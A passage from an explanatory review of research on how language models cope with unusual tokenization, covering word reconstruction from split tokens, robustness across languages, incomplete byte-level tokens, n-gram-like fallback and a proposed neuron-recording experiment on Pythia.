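| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 51.9% | 17.1% | 7.1% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 51.1% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
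| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 53.2% | 40.2% | 11.7% |

The model could use these entries even though it had never received such vectors as input during its original training, and its overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The rebuilt vectors also worked much better than averages, so they contain more than a mixture of the separate tokens. The researchers left out every word that Patchscopes couldn't read, so the result shows only that the model can reuse words that were successfully rebuilt.

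### Whole texts with unfamiliar splits

The experiments so far changed one word at a time. Zheng and colleagues changed the tokens of entire questions in 20 benchmarks, using two methods. One divided the text at random into smaller pieces than usual, and the other gave the model one character per token. The table shows how much of their normal score the models kept on average:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
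|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These percentages can make a model look more robust than it is, because some correct answers come from guessing. On ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-option science questions, OLMo's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 36.4% with single characters. It kept 43% of its score, but only about 19% of its advantage over random guessing. Correcting for guessing makes little difference for Qwen, whose accuracy on the same questions fell only from 94.4% to 90.8%.

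All three models had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. When given text split into single characters, models without this training mostly produced nonsense, such as "I aam glade tio hear", even though they could still recognise the words. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to repeat an unusually split word, the version without instruction tuning succeeded 90.8% of the time and the tuned version 92.0%.

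But the rebuilt words were not quite the same as the intact ones. The researchers showed both versions of the model a misspelled word with normal tokens and a correctly spelled word with unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelled. The two versions were right 48.2% and 55.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions treat unusual tokens like spelling mistakes, and that the untuned version then imitates these mistakes when it writes.

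Separate pieces are sometimes more useful to a model than a word rebuilt from them. Splitting words into single characters raised Llama 3.1's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%. Grouping the digits of long numbers in threes from the right, instead of from the left, raised its accuracy on addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%.

The results are worse outside English. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested models in 27 languages on six benchmarks. Gemma 3 12B coped best with random splits, which lowered its scores by an average of 9.9%. The average drop was 11.4% in Qwen3 8B and 23.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's loss was about twice the 12.3% that Zheng and colleagues had measured in English, though the benchmarks differed. Models were more sensitive to changes in tokenization in languages whose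 words the tokenizer already divides into more pieces.

Ghosh and Jyothi also fine-tuned models on text split into tokens in many different ways, which made the models more robust. Training on English alone helped in other languages too. New stored entries for particular token pairs don't easily explain this, since entries for English words would be little use in Hindi or Thai. At least part of the improvement must come from something more general, such as a better way to combine pieces or less sensitivity to odd input.

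### Rebuilding words from single letters

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside models when each letter is a separate token. They compared the residual stream at each letter with the model's token embeddings and kept the five closest matches. Their recovery score for a layer is the share of the text's normal tokens that appear among that layer's matches.

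| Model | Highest recovery score | Normal accuracy on ARC-Easy | Accuracy with single letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 96.8% | 93.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.8% | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.9% | 88.6% | 52.8% |

All three models rebuilt many of the words, but the recovery score doesn't explain the differences between the models. Qwen had the lowest score but lost the least accuracy. Either it can answer without rebuilding as many words, or it represents them in a way that this comparison doesn't detect. Within a model family, larger models generally had stronger early recovery and lost less accuracy.

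The researchers then removed each word's direction from the residual stream at the positions of its letters, from a chosen layer onwards. Accuracy dropped sharply when the removal started in early layers, but changed little when it started later. In Llama, only about a quarter of the words were readable in the early layers, but removing those directions early still caused much of the drop in accuracy. This suggests the model uses rebuilt words soon after they form.

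Blocking attention between letters of the same word in the first five layers also lowered the recovery scores. The block, as the paper defines it, also stops each letter from attending to itself, which may explain some of the drop. Splitting words randomly into larger pieces gave recovery patterns similar to those for single letters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified the neurons responsible.

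### Tokens that can't stand alone

Unseen combinations cause much more serious failures when the tokens contain incomplete characters. Computers store most non-Latin characters as two or more bytes, and byte-pair encoding can create tokens that start or end in the middle of a character. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "ट能", a Hindi letter followed by a Chinese character. Qwen 2.5's tokenizer puts the first two bytes of the Hindi letter in one token, and its last byte and the whole Chinese character in the next.

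Jang and colleagues built up to 100 such pairs for each of five models. They chose pairs that mix writing systems, because these are very unlikely to occur in training. To avoid tokens the models had barely learned, they used only the better-trained half of each vocabulary, as judged from the embeddings. For comparison, they made pairs of complete tokens that were about equally well trained. They tested each string with four prompts that required the model to repeat it, and counted a failure only if the model got all four wrong.

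| Model | Pairs of incomplete tokens | Pairs of complete tokens | Same text as the incomplete pairs, split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

Four of the five models failed much less often with the sequences in the last column than with the tokenizer's own output. This happened even though the tokenizer never produces those sequences for this text, so they should be just as unfamiliar as artificial splits of English words. The researchers couldn't explain why the fifth model, Command R, was an exception.

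Novelty alone therefore doesn't explain the failures. Most of the pairs of complete tokens were probably rare or absent in training too, although Jang and colleagues didn't check this. The difference is plausibly that a model can still use complete tokens separately when it doesn't recognise the combination. If no pair detector fires, the model can still use "turnip" and "diplomacy", but it can't use a token that contains only two of a Hindi letter's three bytes. The experiment measured only the models' answers, so it can't show whether the detectors failed to fire or fired wrongly.

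Repeating a string is also a limited test of how a model handles ordinary new pairs. A model can copy "prime Coven" correctly even if a shared neuron has added a false signal for "prime factors". A test of meaning would be more likely to reveal that error.

### Falling back on a shorter context

If a token combination is new, a model can base its prediction on part of it. Classic n-gram models do this explicitly, and *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measured how far transformer predictions follow similar rules. The main experiments used a 160-million-parameter model trained on 480 million tokens of simple children's stories.

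Each rule selects some of the recent tokens and predicts the next one from counts in the training text:

$$R_\alpha(t)=\frac{\#\{\alpha\,t\}}{\#\{\alpha\,*\}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the selected context, $t$ is a possible next token and $*$ stands for any token. For "the tired dog", one rule counts what follows that exact phrase. Another drops "tired" and counts what follows "the dog". A third allows any word in place of "tired", so it also counts what follows "the brown dog". With up to seven tokens of context, there are 378 rules. If the exact phrase never occurred, the first rule would give zero divided by zero, and only rules that ignore part of the phrase could give a prediction.

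Nguyen took about 6,000 seven-token sequences from the training text and compared the predictions of five models trained on the same text in different orders. For very rare sequences, the models' predictions often differed from what followed the full sequence in training, but matched a rule that used only its last few tokens. Where the five models agreed, one of Nguyen's rules usually described their predictions well, even if the sequence was rare.

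With the full set of rules, the best-matching rule had the same top prediction as the transformer in 79% of cases on the children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia. Nguyen chose the best rule for each case after seeing the transformer's prediction, which inflates these figures. Nguyen also notes that the rules describe the model's predictions but don't explain why it follows one rule rather than another.

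The test also used runs that had occurred in training at least once, so it covers rare combinations but not unseen ones. The models' fallback to the last few tokens would be expected if detectors for longer runs didn't activate, but the study examined only the models' inputs and outputs, not their neurons.

### Recording the neurons directly

Zheng and colleagues, Ghosh and Jyothi, Jang and colleagues, and Nguyen all measured what models produce. Kaplan and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Busigin and Pinter also examined the models' internals, but only residual stream vectors, attention heads and whole layers. The missing experiment would record individual pair detectors while the model processes combinations that never occurred in its training text.

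Pythia would be a good choice because its training text is public. Researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Count every pair of neighbouring tokens in the training text and list the pairs that never occur.
2. Select the known compound-word neurons and several hundred random neurons from the same early layers, and record which pairs make each one fire.
3. For each neuron, build unseen pairs that contain both, one or neither of the tokens it responds to. Add artificial splits, shuffled non-words and, for comparison, pairs that occurred only a few times.
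4. Put all of these in the same neutral contexts and record each neuron's weighted sum before the activation function, which shows how close a silent neuron came to firing.
5. Where a neuron fires on an unseen combination, set it to zero and check whether the model's predictions change.

Neuron 111 in the smallest Pythia model fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". By the additivity argument, it should also fire on "prime Coven" or "International factors", unless the attention layer has already partly detected the pairs.

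Comparing unseen pairs with rare ones would show whether neurons fire wrongly more often on pairs for which training never corrected them. The artificial splits would help explain why the model fails to rebuild some words. If the neurons that normally help rebuild a word fire for its successful splits but not for its failed ones, their not firing would be a likely cause. If they fire equally in both, the problem must arise elsewhere, perhaps in other neurons that fire wrongly or in later layers that process the result incorrectly.
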